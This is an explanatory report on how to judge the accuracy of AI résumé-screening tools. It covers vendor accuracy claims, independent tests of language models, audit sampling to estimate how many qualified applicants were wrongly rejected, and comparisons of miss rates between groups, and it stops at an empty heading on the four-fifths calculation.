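
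Testing on equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people can similarly produce a precision that an employer with few qualified applicants will never see.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results also raises the reported accuracy. If a vendor tries 20 unrelated programs that guess at random on the same 100 applicants, half of them qualified, the best program will get about 59 right on average. Different cut-offs on a single score tend to be right and wrong about the same applicants, so the gain from picking the best one is usually smaller. A vendor can avoid this by fixing the cut-off first and then testing it on new applicants.

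The vendor may also leave undecided cases out of the percentage. A screen that decides 600 of 1,000 applications and gets 570 right is 95% accurate on those 600. Leaving the other 400 to a recruiter may be sensible, but if nobody reads them, the screen has in effect rejected every qualified person among them.

### Two published claims

In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues published a survey of public information about 18 start-ups that sold pre-employment assessments. According to Wilson and colleagues, Raghavan's group paid particular attention to claims about the four-fifths rule, the US guideline on differences in selection rates between groups. More recently, Muscarella read the eight highest-ranking online guides to AI résumé screening for employers and found that none cited a study of whether the software ranks applicants correctly. Braintrust has an interest in that finding because it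 sells AI interviews as an alternative to résumé screening.

MokaHR, a recruitment platform based in Singapore, advertises "87% human-consistency matching and 97% resume parsing precision". It deserves credit for separating the two figures and for defining accuracy as agreement with recruiters' decisions. The claim itself doesn't include the number of applications tested or the share that recruiters rejected. Without that share, 87% is hard to interpret. At the company in *Hiring as Exploration*, a screen that rejected everyone would score 95%, eight percentage points higher.

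GoPerfect's *AI Resume Screening Accuracy Compared* reports figures from more than 12,000 screening decisions in early 2026. The company's software scores résumés from 1 to 5.

| Published figure | What counted as correct | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 78% | The candidate advanced to an interview | 4.0 or above |
| Recall 82% | The employer later hired the candidate | 3.5 or above |
| False positive rate 12% | Not stated | Not stated |
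| False negative rate 14% | Not stated | Not stated |

Publishing precision and recall separately is better than publishing a single accuracy figure, but these two figures don't describe the same test. They use different labels, and recall uses a lower cut-off, which makes it higher than it would be at 4.0. The software also automatically approves candidates who score above 4.0 and skips those below 3.0. Candidates may therefore have been interviewed because of their scores, in which case the interviews don't confirm that the scores were right. A qualified person who scored 2.9 had little chance of being hired, so the recall figure probably wouldn't count them as a miss.

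The reported miss rate of 14% is also inconsistent with the recall of 82%, which implies a miss rate of 18%. The 14% must come from another label, another cut-off or a mistake. If the precision, recall and false positive rate came from a single test, about a third of the applicants would have to be qualified. With 5% qualified, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 26%.

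GoPerfect also says that a recall of 85% on 10,000 résumés means 1,500 missed candidates. That is true only if all 10,000 applicants are qualified; if 2% are, the screen misses 30. The page lists precision and recall for seven competitors but doesn't link those figures to the competitors' own reports, so a buyer should ask each company directly.

### Questions for a vendor

- What did you count as a correct decision, and who made that judgement? If it was a recruiter, had she already seen the software's score?
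- Where did the test applicants come from, what share of them were qualified, and how many failed a basic requirement such as a licence?
- At the cut-off we would use, how many correct passes, false positives, wrongful rejections and correct rejections were there? Did you choose that cut-off before the test?
- What happens to applicants whom the software can't score or puts on hold, and how did you count them?
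- Have you compared scores with later job performance? For which jobs and how many people, and what was the correlation before any correction for range restriction?
- What do you know about the people the screen rejected?
- Which model produces the scores, and will you repeat the test when you replace it? Does the same résumé get the same score twice? Muscarella found no published measurement of this for language models and suggests asking the vendor to run the test during the demonstration.
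- Will you run the software on our own applications before we sign? GoPerfect suggests using 500 to 1,000 résumés from the last hiring round that the buyer's team has labelled by hand. The team should finish labelling before it sees any scores.

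## What independent tests of accuracy have found

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the 18 assessment vendors Raghavan and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had published validation studies of its models. Outside researchers have since run their own tests, mostly on general-purpose language models rather than the commercial products built around them. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use such models unmodified to screen applicants, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

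### Pairs with a known better candidate

To avoid relying on recruiters' past decisions, Castleman and colleagues created résumés that they could already rank by qualifications. For each of 186 job descriptions, they had language models extract the required and preferred qualifications and write a résumé that met all the required ones and none of the preferred ones. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The model under test saw two résumés in random order and either chose one or abstained.

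The table shows how often each of the nine models chose the better candidate. The lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one for résumés written by Gemini. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it chose the worse candidate instead of abstaining.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that were wrong choices |
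|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
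| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average, at 96%. But when the candidates differed by only one qualification, it chose the better candidate 87 to 93% of the time. Castleman and colleagues think such close pairs are common in competitive hiring, so the first column may be the most relevant to a strong applicant.

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, at least 84% of the errors were abstentions. An abstention does the better candidate little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but that protection is lost if the employer's software breaks ties at random or treats an abstention as a rejection. Claude Sonnet 4 got 4% of pairs wrong but chose the worse candidate in only about 0.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose the worse candidate in about 18% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B scored no better than a coin toss on the closest pairs, mainly because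 it abstained so often.

This test treats a candidate as better if they have every relevant qualification the other has, plus at least one more. That makes the order clear, but a recruiter might think the difference trivial. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built résumés in a similar way and asked experts in the relevant fields to compare pairs that differed by one qualification. The experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgments, even though the edited text was highlighted. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable opinions about a small difference.

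Constructed résumés are also easier to judge than real ones. Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with software engineers' résumés from Reddit, which they edited to create the same differences. Scores fell by nine percentage points on average, mostly because the models abstained more. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 97% on constructed software résumés to 92% on the real ones, GPT-5's from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 72% to 43%. The test used only ten real résumés for this occupation, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

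Scores also varied with the occupation and the wording of the instructions. They were six points lower on average for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. Rephrasing the instructions by hand lowered scores by six points on average, and Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 96% to 69%. A buyer who changes a vendor's prompt may therefore noticeably change the screen's accuracy.

### Pairs with equal qualifications

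A valid screen must also ignore what is irrelevant to the job. To test this, Castleman and colleagues gave the models pairs of candidates with the same qualifications but different cues to race and gender. The cue was either a name or something more explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. The correct response was to abstain from choosing between the candidates.

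Most models abstained less than 90% of the time. Some justified a choice by citing "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. When the cues were explicit, the models chose White men in 14% of the relevant pairs and Black men, Black women and White women in 22 to 25%. When the only cue was a name, the rates ranged from 10 to 12%.

A model that often abstains will do well on pairs of equally qualified candidates and badly on pairs where one candidate is better, so a vendor's accuracy claim is incomplete without results for both. For software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 96% of equal pairs but picked the better candidate in only 72% of unequal ones.

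### From pairs to a shortlist

A model that is right about 96% of pairs will not necessarily put the best candidate first 96% of the time. Suppose 21 people apply and the model compares the best of them with each of the other 20. If its errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, she wins all 20 comparisons with a probability of

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

or 44%. If the model is right about only 87% of pairs, as Claude Sonnet 4 was on the harder set of close pairs, her chance falls to 6%.

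The errors probably aren't independent. If the model misreads something in the best candidate's résumé, it may repeat the mistake in several comparisons. The errors would then be concentrated on fewer candidates, which raises her chance of winning every comparison. Without the assumption of independence, her chance could be anywhere from 20%, if no two errors occur together, to 96%, if they always do.

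Abstentions matter even more. Since only about 7% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors were wrong choices, the best candidate would lose none of the 20 comparisons about 95% of the time, again assuming independence. She would tie some, though, and if the software settled each tie with a coin toss, she would win all 20 about 65% of the time.

If the employer interviews five people, she can also lose a comparison or two and still get an interview. Many of her rivals may be much weaker than the candidates in the test, which would make them easier to tell apart from her. The 44% is therefore a poor forecast for any real shortlist, but a buyer should still ask whether a vendor's percentage refers to pairs, applicants or shortlists.

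### Scores, pass/fail answers and comparisons

The same model can also look better or worse depending on what form of answer the employer asks for. Roy and colleagues tested this with 210 résumés for 14 roles in India, in information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. Each role had one baseline résumé that met the requirements and 14 edited versions. The researchers asked four models, all newer than most of those in the table above, for six kinds of judgment:

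- a pass/fail decision
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of qualifications
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four résumés.

Each question was put to a model 20 times, and the answers were averaged. Removing a required qualification from a résumé should have lowered its average score or its pass rate. The table shows in how many of the 14 roles that happened.

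| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Missing qualifications lowered scores far more reliably than they changed pass/fail answers. The comparison somewhat favours scores, because any fall in the average counted, however small. Random variation would lower the average in about half the roles, but it wouldn't do so in 13 or 14 of the 14.

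When three required qualifications were removed from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still passed the résumé every time.

Models giving pass/fail answers also wrongly rejected some résumés. For four roles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed résumés more often after the researchers added a preferred qualification, so it must have rejected the baseline résumé at least once for each role, even though that résumé met every requirement. The same is true of MiniMax-M3 for two roles.

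Models use the scoring scale differently. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A score of 60 would therefore be a pass from the first two models and a fail from the others, so an employer that changes models without resetting the cut-off can change who gets rejected. With checklists, the models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

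All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last. An employer can reduce the problem by running each comparison in both orders and sending the case to a recruiter if the answers conflict. Names had little or no effect on average, except that Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores differed between some groups of names common in the United States.

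Different models can also give different results for the same applicant. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models differed in their final judgment on 39% of résumés. ERE's *AI Gave a Waiter a 92% Score for a Finance Director Job* (2025) reports that a waiter's résumé stuffed with financial jargon scored 92 out of 100 with one model and 9 with another. That was a single résumé and the models are now old, but a buyer can easily repeat the test.

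### Keyword and semantic matching in a simulation

Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, simulated a keyword screen for applicants who describe the same skills in different words. The simulation used 1,000 invented résumé–job pairs. In 500 of them, the candidate was qualified, meaning she had at least 80% of the required skills. A program then wrote each skill in randomly chosen wording, such as a synonym or an acronym.

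The keyword screen passed candidates whose résumés contained at least 40% of the required terms. The other screen used semantic matching, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It passed candidates whose résumés had numbers close enough to those of the job description.

| | Keyword matching | Semantic matching |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates rejected, of 500 | 239 | 51 |
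| Miss rate | 48% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 61% |
| Accuracy (calculated from the rows above) | 73% | 66% |

Keyword matching was the more accurate of the two but rejected more than four times as many qualified people. Accuracy can therefore mislead a buyer even when half the candidates are qualified.

These results come from a simulation, so they don't show how many qualified people real keyword screens reject. Fofanah built varied wording into the data and acknowledges that the direction of the result was therefore expected. When candidates mostly used standard terms, keyword matching had an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for semantic matching. When wording varied most, keyword matching scored 0.28 and semantic matching scored 0.69. How many qualified people a real keyword screen would miss depends heavily on how closely applicants copy the posting's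 language.

The cut-offs also explain part of the difference. With a stricter cut-off, semantic matching found 49% of the qualified candidates at a precision of 75%. Keyword matching found 52% at a precision of 90%, so it was the better screen at roughly equal recall. With the looser cut-off, semantic matching missed few qualified candidates but passed about 57% of the unqualified ones. If only 200 of 10,000 applicants were qualified and these rates held, it would pass about 180 qualified and 5,600 unqualified people. The keyword screen would pass about 104 qualified and 570 unqualified. Fofanah therefore recommends using semantic matching to find candidates for a person to review, not to reject people automatically.

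Fofanah (2026) calls the miss rate "algorithmic friction" in *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*. The formula counts every qualified candidate who was rejected, whatever the reason, although the term suggests that the software misunderstood the candidate's wording.

In that paper's simulation, algorithmic friction was 55% for keyword matching and 8% for semantic matching. Precision rose from 62% to 89% with semantic matching, whereas in the other simulation it fell from 90% to 61%. In both simulations, semantic matching missed fewer people when wording varied, but the results don't settle whether it also lets more unqualified people through. Fofanah says the two screens were set to pass similar numbers of candidates, yet the published precision and recall imply that the semantic screen passed about 40% more.

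### Tests on real recruitment records

Since Castleman and colleagues ran their test, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have tested 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on Chinese recruitment tasks in *EHR-BENCH*. In one task, the model read a résumé and a job description and decided whether they matched. This task used 900 pairs from real recruitment records and 486 constructed pairs that experts had labelled.

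The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true matches accepted and the share of false matches rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. The table gives the results for five of the models, including those with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

| Model | True matches accepted (real pairs) | False matches rejected (real pairs) | Balanced accuracy (real pairs) | Balanced accuracy (constructed pairs) |
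|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 28% | 54% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 74% | 34% | 54% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 33% | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71% | 42% | 57% | 90% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

On the real pairs, the models rejected between 19% and 51% of the true matches, but their balanced accuracy hardly differed. Models that accepted more true matches generally accepted more false ones too. MiniMax-M3 was stricter than Gemini 3.5 Flash but not much better at telling true matches from false ones.

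The test is weak evidence that these models judge applicants barely better than chance. A pair counted as a true match if the records showed that the employer was satisfied with the candidate. Of the 422 false matches, 207 were people who had looked at the job but never applied, which is little evidence of whether they could do it. The résumés were also very short, with a median of about 155 characters, or roughly two lines of text.

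Another result gives more reason to doubt the labels. Yang and colleagues trained a simple program on the same kind of records and showed it only the job description, with nothing about the candidate. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 63%, higher than any of the 12 language models. The recorded outcomes evidently depended a good deal on the job, a pattern that a model not trained on those records could not have learned.

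A private set of recruitment records has more realistic labels, because recruitment staff had passed or failed each résumé. Five of the models scored between 61% and 66% on these records, much worse than on the constructed pairs. An in-house system scored 74%, but it may have learned from similar decisions, and several Alibaba employees co-wrote the paper.

*RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, tested GPT-5.2 and a keyword screen against actual interview decisions. Professional recruiters had put forward 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at start-ups, and 31% of them reached an interview. Given one candidate who was interviewed and one who wasn't, GPT-5.2 ranked the interviewed one higher 62% of the time. That rose to 68.5% when the model also had examples of similar candidates who had been accepted before and a description of what the hiring manager wanted. The keyword screen managed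 54.5%, barely better than chance. The language model's results are close to the 64% in *Hiring as Exploration* for predicting which interviewees were hired.

The test set had only 470 candidates, so differences of a few points between versions could be due to chance. The keyword figure may come from a different set of candidates, because the table that reports it gives a precision of 31.1% for accepting everyone. That is the interview rate for all 1,594 candidates, while the rate in the test set was 30.2%. The label is the employer's decision, which Sood notes can reflect company politics and market conditions as well as the candidate's ability.

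The best version of the system ranked a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one 98% of the time on 26 invented résumés, compared with 68.5% on the real records. All four versions also rejected the seven résumés designed to fool them, including one stuffed with keywords. Part of the gap between the two scores arose because recruiters had already removed most of the obviously unsuitable people from the real records, so the system might score higher than 68.5% on an open pool of applicants.

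## Estimating how many qualified applicants were rejected

Neither tests on other people's résumés nor employers' own impressions can show how many qualified applicants an employer's screen rejects. Of the employers surveyed by Fuller and colleagues, 94% had the impression that their hiring process filters out capable middle-skills candidates. In a companion survey of people who were, or had been, out of work or underemployed, 87% of those with middle skills similarly said that employers discard their applications for jobs they could do.

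The 94% is a share of employers, not of applicants. An employer that wrongly rejects one person a year and an employer that wrongly rejects half its qualified applicants could both have said yes. The survey also found that 78% of business leaders thought filtering removed at least half of middle-skills candidates, but that estimate includes unqualified candidates. Screen B, the invented screen, passes 150 of 200 qualified applicants and 100 others. It removes 97.5% of its 10,000 applicants but only 25% of the qualified ones, which is its miss rate.

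### Reading a sample of the rejected applications

To measure the miss rate, someone has to read applications that the screen rejected. Lawyers face the same problem when software selects which of a million documents they will review for a lawsuit, and much of the useful statistical work comes from legal document review.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the applications that passed is not enough to estimate how many qualified applicants were rejected. Two sets of applicants could have identical passed applications, even if everyone rejected from one set was unqualified and everyone rejected from the other was qualified. An auditor who reads only the passed applications can't tell the two sets apart.

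An employer can audit a screen already in use as follows:

1. Write down what counts as qualified before anyone reads an application. The standard should be what the job needs, which may be less than the posting asks for.
2. Fix the screen's settings and the size of the sample.
3. Draw a random sample of the applications that never reached a recruiter. Include those that a rule removed, those the software couldn't score and those ranked so low that nobody opened them.
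4. Mix the sample with passed applications, remove the scores and outcomes, and have reviewers judge each one against the written standard.
5. Multiply the share of qualified people in the rejected sample by the size of the whole rejected pile.

The last step estimates the number of wrongful rejections, and recall follows from it:

recall = qualified people passed / (qualified people passed + estimated qualified people rejected)

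Mixing the two piles keeps reviewers from knowing whom the software rejected, since a reviewer who knows may look for reasons to agree. It also means the same people apply the same standard to both parts of the formula. If the employer lowers the cut-off after seeing whom the screen missed, it needs a fresh sample to test the new setting, because it chose that setting to fix the misses in the old sample.

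Reviewers can judge only what an application contains. A qualified person with a poor résumé will look unqualified to them too, so the audit may still undercount wrongful rejections. A short call or a work sample can settle the doubtful cases.

### How many applications to read

Screen B rejected 9,750 people, of whom 50 were qualified. Suppose reviewers judge all 250 applications that passed, correctly find 150 qualified people, and then read a random sample of 300 rejected applications. Each of the 50 qualified people who were rejected has a 3.1% chance of being in the sample, so there is about a 21% chance (0.969⁵⁰) that the sample includes none of them. The table shows what the employer would conclude from each possible result.

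| Qualified people found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated wrongful rejections | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 82% |
| 2 | 26% | 65 | 70% |
| 3 | 13% | 98 | 61% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 130 or more | 54% or less |

None of these results gives the true recall, which is 75%. Each person in the sample represents 32.5 people in the pile, so finding one qualified applicant lowers the estimate by 18 percentage points, and finding a second lowers it by another 12.

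A sample with no qualified applicants doesn't prove that the screen rejected none. If 1% of the rejected pile were qualified, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The employer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1%. As many as 97 qualified applicants could still have been rejected, and recall could be as low as 61%. The result is still useful because it makes very low recall unlikely. If the screen had missed 150 of the 200 qualified applicants, a sample of 300 would have contained none of them only about 1% of the time.

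A tighter limit requires reading many more applications. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that an auditor must read 299 without finding a qualified applicant to establish a limit of 1%, and 598 for a limit of 0.5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1%, or about ten people in Screen B's pile, requires 2,995. If reviewers read 3,000 of Screen B's rejections, they would find about 15 qualified people, and the recall estimate would usually fall between 68% and 84%. Reading that many would take 250 hours at five minutes each. An employer that uses the same screen for many similar jobs can draw one sample from all of them, though the average could hide one job where the screen works badly.

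*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the general rule that the sample needed to estimate recall grows in inverse proportion to how common the relevant items are. If qualified applicants are half as common, the sample must be twice as large.

A quoted margin of error can hide this problem. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises people who promote legal-review software for implying that a sample's margin of error also applies to recall. A sample of 385 has a margin of at most five percentage points, but that margin applies to the share of the rejected pile that is qualified. Five per cent of Screen B's rejected pile is 488 people, more than twice the number of qualified applicants. The actual margin is narrower, about 0.7 points, because qualified people are so rare in the pile. That is still 68 people, enough to lower the recall estimate from 75%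 to 56%.

Small samples also tend to make a screen look more accurate than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a document search whose true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 documents from each pile, the estimates average 31%. Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own software have a reason to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to contain a miss. With a sample of 50 rejected applicants, Screen B's owner would find no qualified people 77% of the time and could report a recall of 100%. A report should therefore give the sample size and the lower limit on recall along with the estimate.

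### When the reviewers make mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers never make mistakes. When nearly everyone in the pile is unqualified, even a low error rate can produce more false findings than real ones. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1% of unqualified people to be qualified. In a sample of 300 from Screen B's rejections, they would make about three such errors, twice the number of qualified people they could expect to find. Scaled up to the whole pile, those errors would add 97 to the estimate of wrongful rejections.

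A second reviewer should assess every rejected applicant whom the first reviewer judged qualified, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This takes little time because there will be few such applicants. The second reviewer should also read some of the applications that the first reviewer judged unqualified, to look for qualified people the first reviewer missed.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

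If a screen's scores reflect how qualified applicants are, most of the qualified people it rejects should have scored just below the cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 of Screen B's rejections fall in this band and include 40 of the 50 qualified people. The remaining 8,750 rejections scored lower and include the other 10 qualified people. Reviewers still read 300 applications, but take 200 from the band near the cut-off and 100 from the rest. They can now expect to find about eight qualified people instead of one or two, and they will almost always find at least one.

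The employer can't scale up this sample as if it were a simple random one. Eight finds in 300 would suggest 260 wrongful rejections among 9,750 people and a recall of 37%. Each group has to be scaled up separately:

estimated wrongful rejections = (8 / 200) × 1,000 + (0 / 100) × 8,750 = 40

That puts estimated recall at 79%, close to the true 75%. Each person sampled near the cut-off represents five people, and each sampled low scorer represents 87.5. If the reviewers find one qualified person among the sampled low scorers, which will happen about 11% of the time, the estimate rises to 128 wrongful rejections and estimated recall falls to 54%.

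Sampling this way usually gives a better estimate, but it raises the upper limit on how many qualified people could have been rejected. If none of the 100 low scorers sampled is qualified, that group could still contain up to about 260 qualified people, whereas the simple random sample put the limit for the whole pile at 97. The method also depends on the scores being roughly right. A parser that fails to read a résumé, or a keyword screen that doesn't recognise an applicant's wording, can put a highly qualified person at the bottom. An employer that suspects such failures should read more of the lowest-scoring applications.

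### Test applications, random interviews and later jobs

An employer can also submit test applications whose quality it already knows, like the invented résumés that Fofanah used in simulations. These can all be qualified, so the employer doesn't have to search thousands of real applications for a few qualified ones. If 59 varied, qualified test applications all pass, the miss rate for applications of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. If one fails, the employer can change a single line and resubmit it to find out why.

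Planted test applications can include only the problems their writer has thought of, and real applicants will have others. They are a good way to find particular faults, but they don't give the miss rate among the people who actually apply. The employer should also mark them in its own records so that no recruiter tries to arrange an interview.

An employer can also interview a small random share of the applicants the screen would reject, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. An interview shows more than a résumé, and if the employer hires some of these applicants, it can later see how well they do the job. But interviews are expensive. If Screen B's owner interviewed one in 100 of the rejected applicants, it would hold 98 interviews, with a 60% chance of finding no one qualified. On average, it would take 195 interviews to find one qualified applicant. In the band near the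 cut-off it would take 25, so the employer might give applicants there a higher chance of an interview and weight the results to correct for this.

Following rejected applicants' later careers costs less, and researchers have tracked applicants' later jobs in at least one field experiment. If a rejected applicant soon gets a similar job elsewhere, the rejection may have been a mistake. But the other employer may have had a lower standard or needed different skills, and public career profiles don't cover everyone. The method can also miss the worst failures, because if several employers use the same screen, they may all reject a qualified person whom it misjudges, and her lack of a similar job will make the first rejection look correct.

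### Interviewing people the software is unsure about

Random interviews mostly go to people who were rejected for good reason. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman instead propose giving some interviews to applicants for whom the software has too little information to make a confident prediction.

They built two programs from the US company's records for 2016 and 2017, which included the outcomes of 2,617 interviews. Both programs estimate the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. The standard program picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring program adds a bonus for uncertainty:

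score = estimated chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants who differ from those in the program's data. If the company has interviewed few theatre graduates, for example, a theatre graduate gets a larger bonus, which shrinks as the program gets results for more of them.

The researchers then ran both programs on 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the programs after every 100 applicants. Each program chose the same number of applicants as the recruiters had interviewed.

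| Who chose the interviewees | Share the company would hire | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% (actual) | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard program | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring program | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% | 38% |

Both programs did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The exploring program's gain was slightly smaller, but it selected nearly six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that the standard program did. A strong hiring rate among interviewees is therefore weak evidence about who has been left out.

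The programs never ran live, so their hiring rates are estimates based on similar applicants whom the company did interview. The programs could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Actual outcomes are consistent with these estimates, though. The researchers ranked the interviewees twice, once by the exploring program's scores and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The company hired 17% of those whom only the exploring program put in the top half, compared with 6% of those whom only the recruiter model put there.

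The study also has evidence that recruiters wrongly rejected applicants. The company assigned applicants to recruiters more or less at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. Applicants passed by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those passed by lenient ones. The additional people whom lenient recruiters let through did about as well in interviews, so strict recruiters were apparently rejecting many applicants who were just as good. An employer could test software the same way by randomly assigning applicants to a higher or lower cut-off and comparing how those who pass each one do in interviews.

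Exploration finds qualified people whom a standard program would overlook, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. Because the program chooses unusual applicants rather than a random sample, an employer can't generalize from the results to everyone who was rejected. The main benefit of exploration is better information for later decisions. In simulations where the quality of applicants changed over time, *Hiring as Exploration* found that exploring programs learned about the change more effectively than standard ones.

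### Counting every miss before the screen goes live

An employer that hasn't started using its screen yet can avoid sampling. For one hiring round, recruiters read every application while the software scores them in the background. The employer then counts how many of the applicants the recruiters chose the software would have rejected.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a national funding programme in India. A committee had already decided on all 959 proposals and sent 323 to expert review. The paper compares the committee's decisions with those of a keyword method, which used word lists written for the programme, and a large language model.

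| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals missed, of 323 | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Unselected proposals passed, of 636 | 115 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The language model was 72% accurate, compared with 66% for rejecting every proposal, but it missed more than half of the proposals that the committee selected. The researchers had given the model fixed rules for excluding proposals outside the programme's scope, which may explain some of its misses, so the result is weak evidence that keyword methods are better in general. The comparison also treats all the committee's decisions as correct, though some may have been wrong.

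Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that early screening should be judged mainly by recall, because expert reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes but never see a good one that the screen removed. This reasoning also applies to hiring when a recruiter reads the applications that pass, but it applies less well when each pass leads straight to an expensive interview.

Even the keyword method missed a fifth of the selected proposals, which is a lot for a process meant to protect recall. One remedy would be to reject a proposal only when both methods reject it, which would lower the number of rejections from the keyword method's 589 to 495. Reviewers would have 94 more proposals to read, and the process would miss at most 68 selected proposals.

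## Testing whether wrongful rejections fall more on some groups

Screen B, the invented screen, wrongly rejected 50 of its 200 qualified applicants. Those 50 could be evenly split between men and women, or nearly all women.

Two tests compare groups. The *impact ratio* compares how often the screen passes applicants from each group, qualified or not:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the most selected group's selection rate

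The *miss-rate gap* compares how often it rejects the qualified applicants in each group:

miss-rate gap = one group's miss rate − another group's miss rate

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines both the impact ratio and the miss-rate gap, but expresses the gap as a difference in recall, which is the same number with the opposite sign. An employer can calculate the impact ratio from a record of who passed, but calculating the gap also requires finding out who was qualified.

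### Equal selection rates, unequal miss rates

Suppose Screen B's 10,000 applicants belong to two groups of 5,000, called X and Y, with 100 qualified people in each.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 90 | 60 |
| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Unqualified, passed | 35 | 65 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 4,865 | 4,835 |
| **Selection rate** | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **Accuracy** | 99.1% | 97.9% |
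| **Miss rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Precision** | 72% | 48% |

The screen passes 125 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The accuracy figures differ by just over one percentage point, which few buyers would worry about. Yet the screen rejects qualified people from Group Y four times as often as qualified people from Group X, a miss-rate gap of 30 percentage points. The totals match because the screen rejects 40 qualified people from Group Y but also passes more unqualified people from that group.

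The screen is worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in Group Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that this can happen when the training data include few people from a group. Someone who looked only at precision might think the screen favours Group Y, since more than half of the people it passes from that group are unqualified.

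A low impact ratio doesn't by itself show that a screen rejected anyone qualified. Suppose two groups have 5,000 applicants each, and 200 people in Group X and 100 in Group Y hold a licence that the job requires. If the screen passes exactly those 300, the selection rates are 4% and 2%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, but the miss rate is zero in both groups. The ratio is still a good reason to ask whether the job really requires the licence.

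Measuring the miss-rate gap takes more work than measuring one overall miss rate, because reviewers need a sample of rejected applications from each group. Screen B rejected 4,875 people in each group. Random samples of 300 would contain, on average, 0.6 qualified people from Group X and 2.5 from Group Y. In about one audit in five, reviewers would find no more qualified people in Group Y's sample than in Group X's, despite the large gap. With 3,000 applications from each group, they would find about 6 and 25 on average, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

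### The four-fifths calculation

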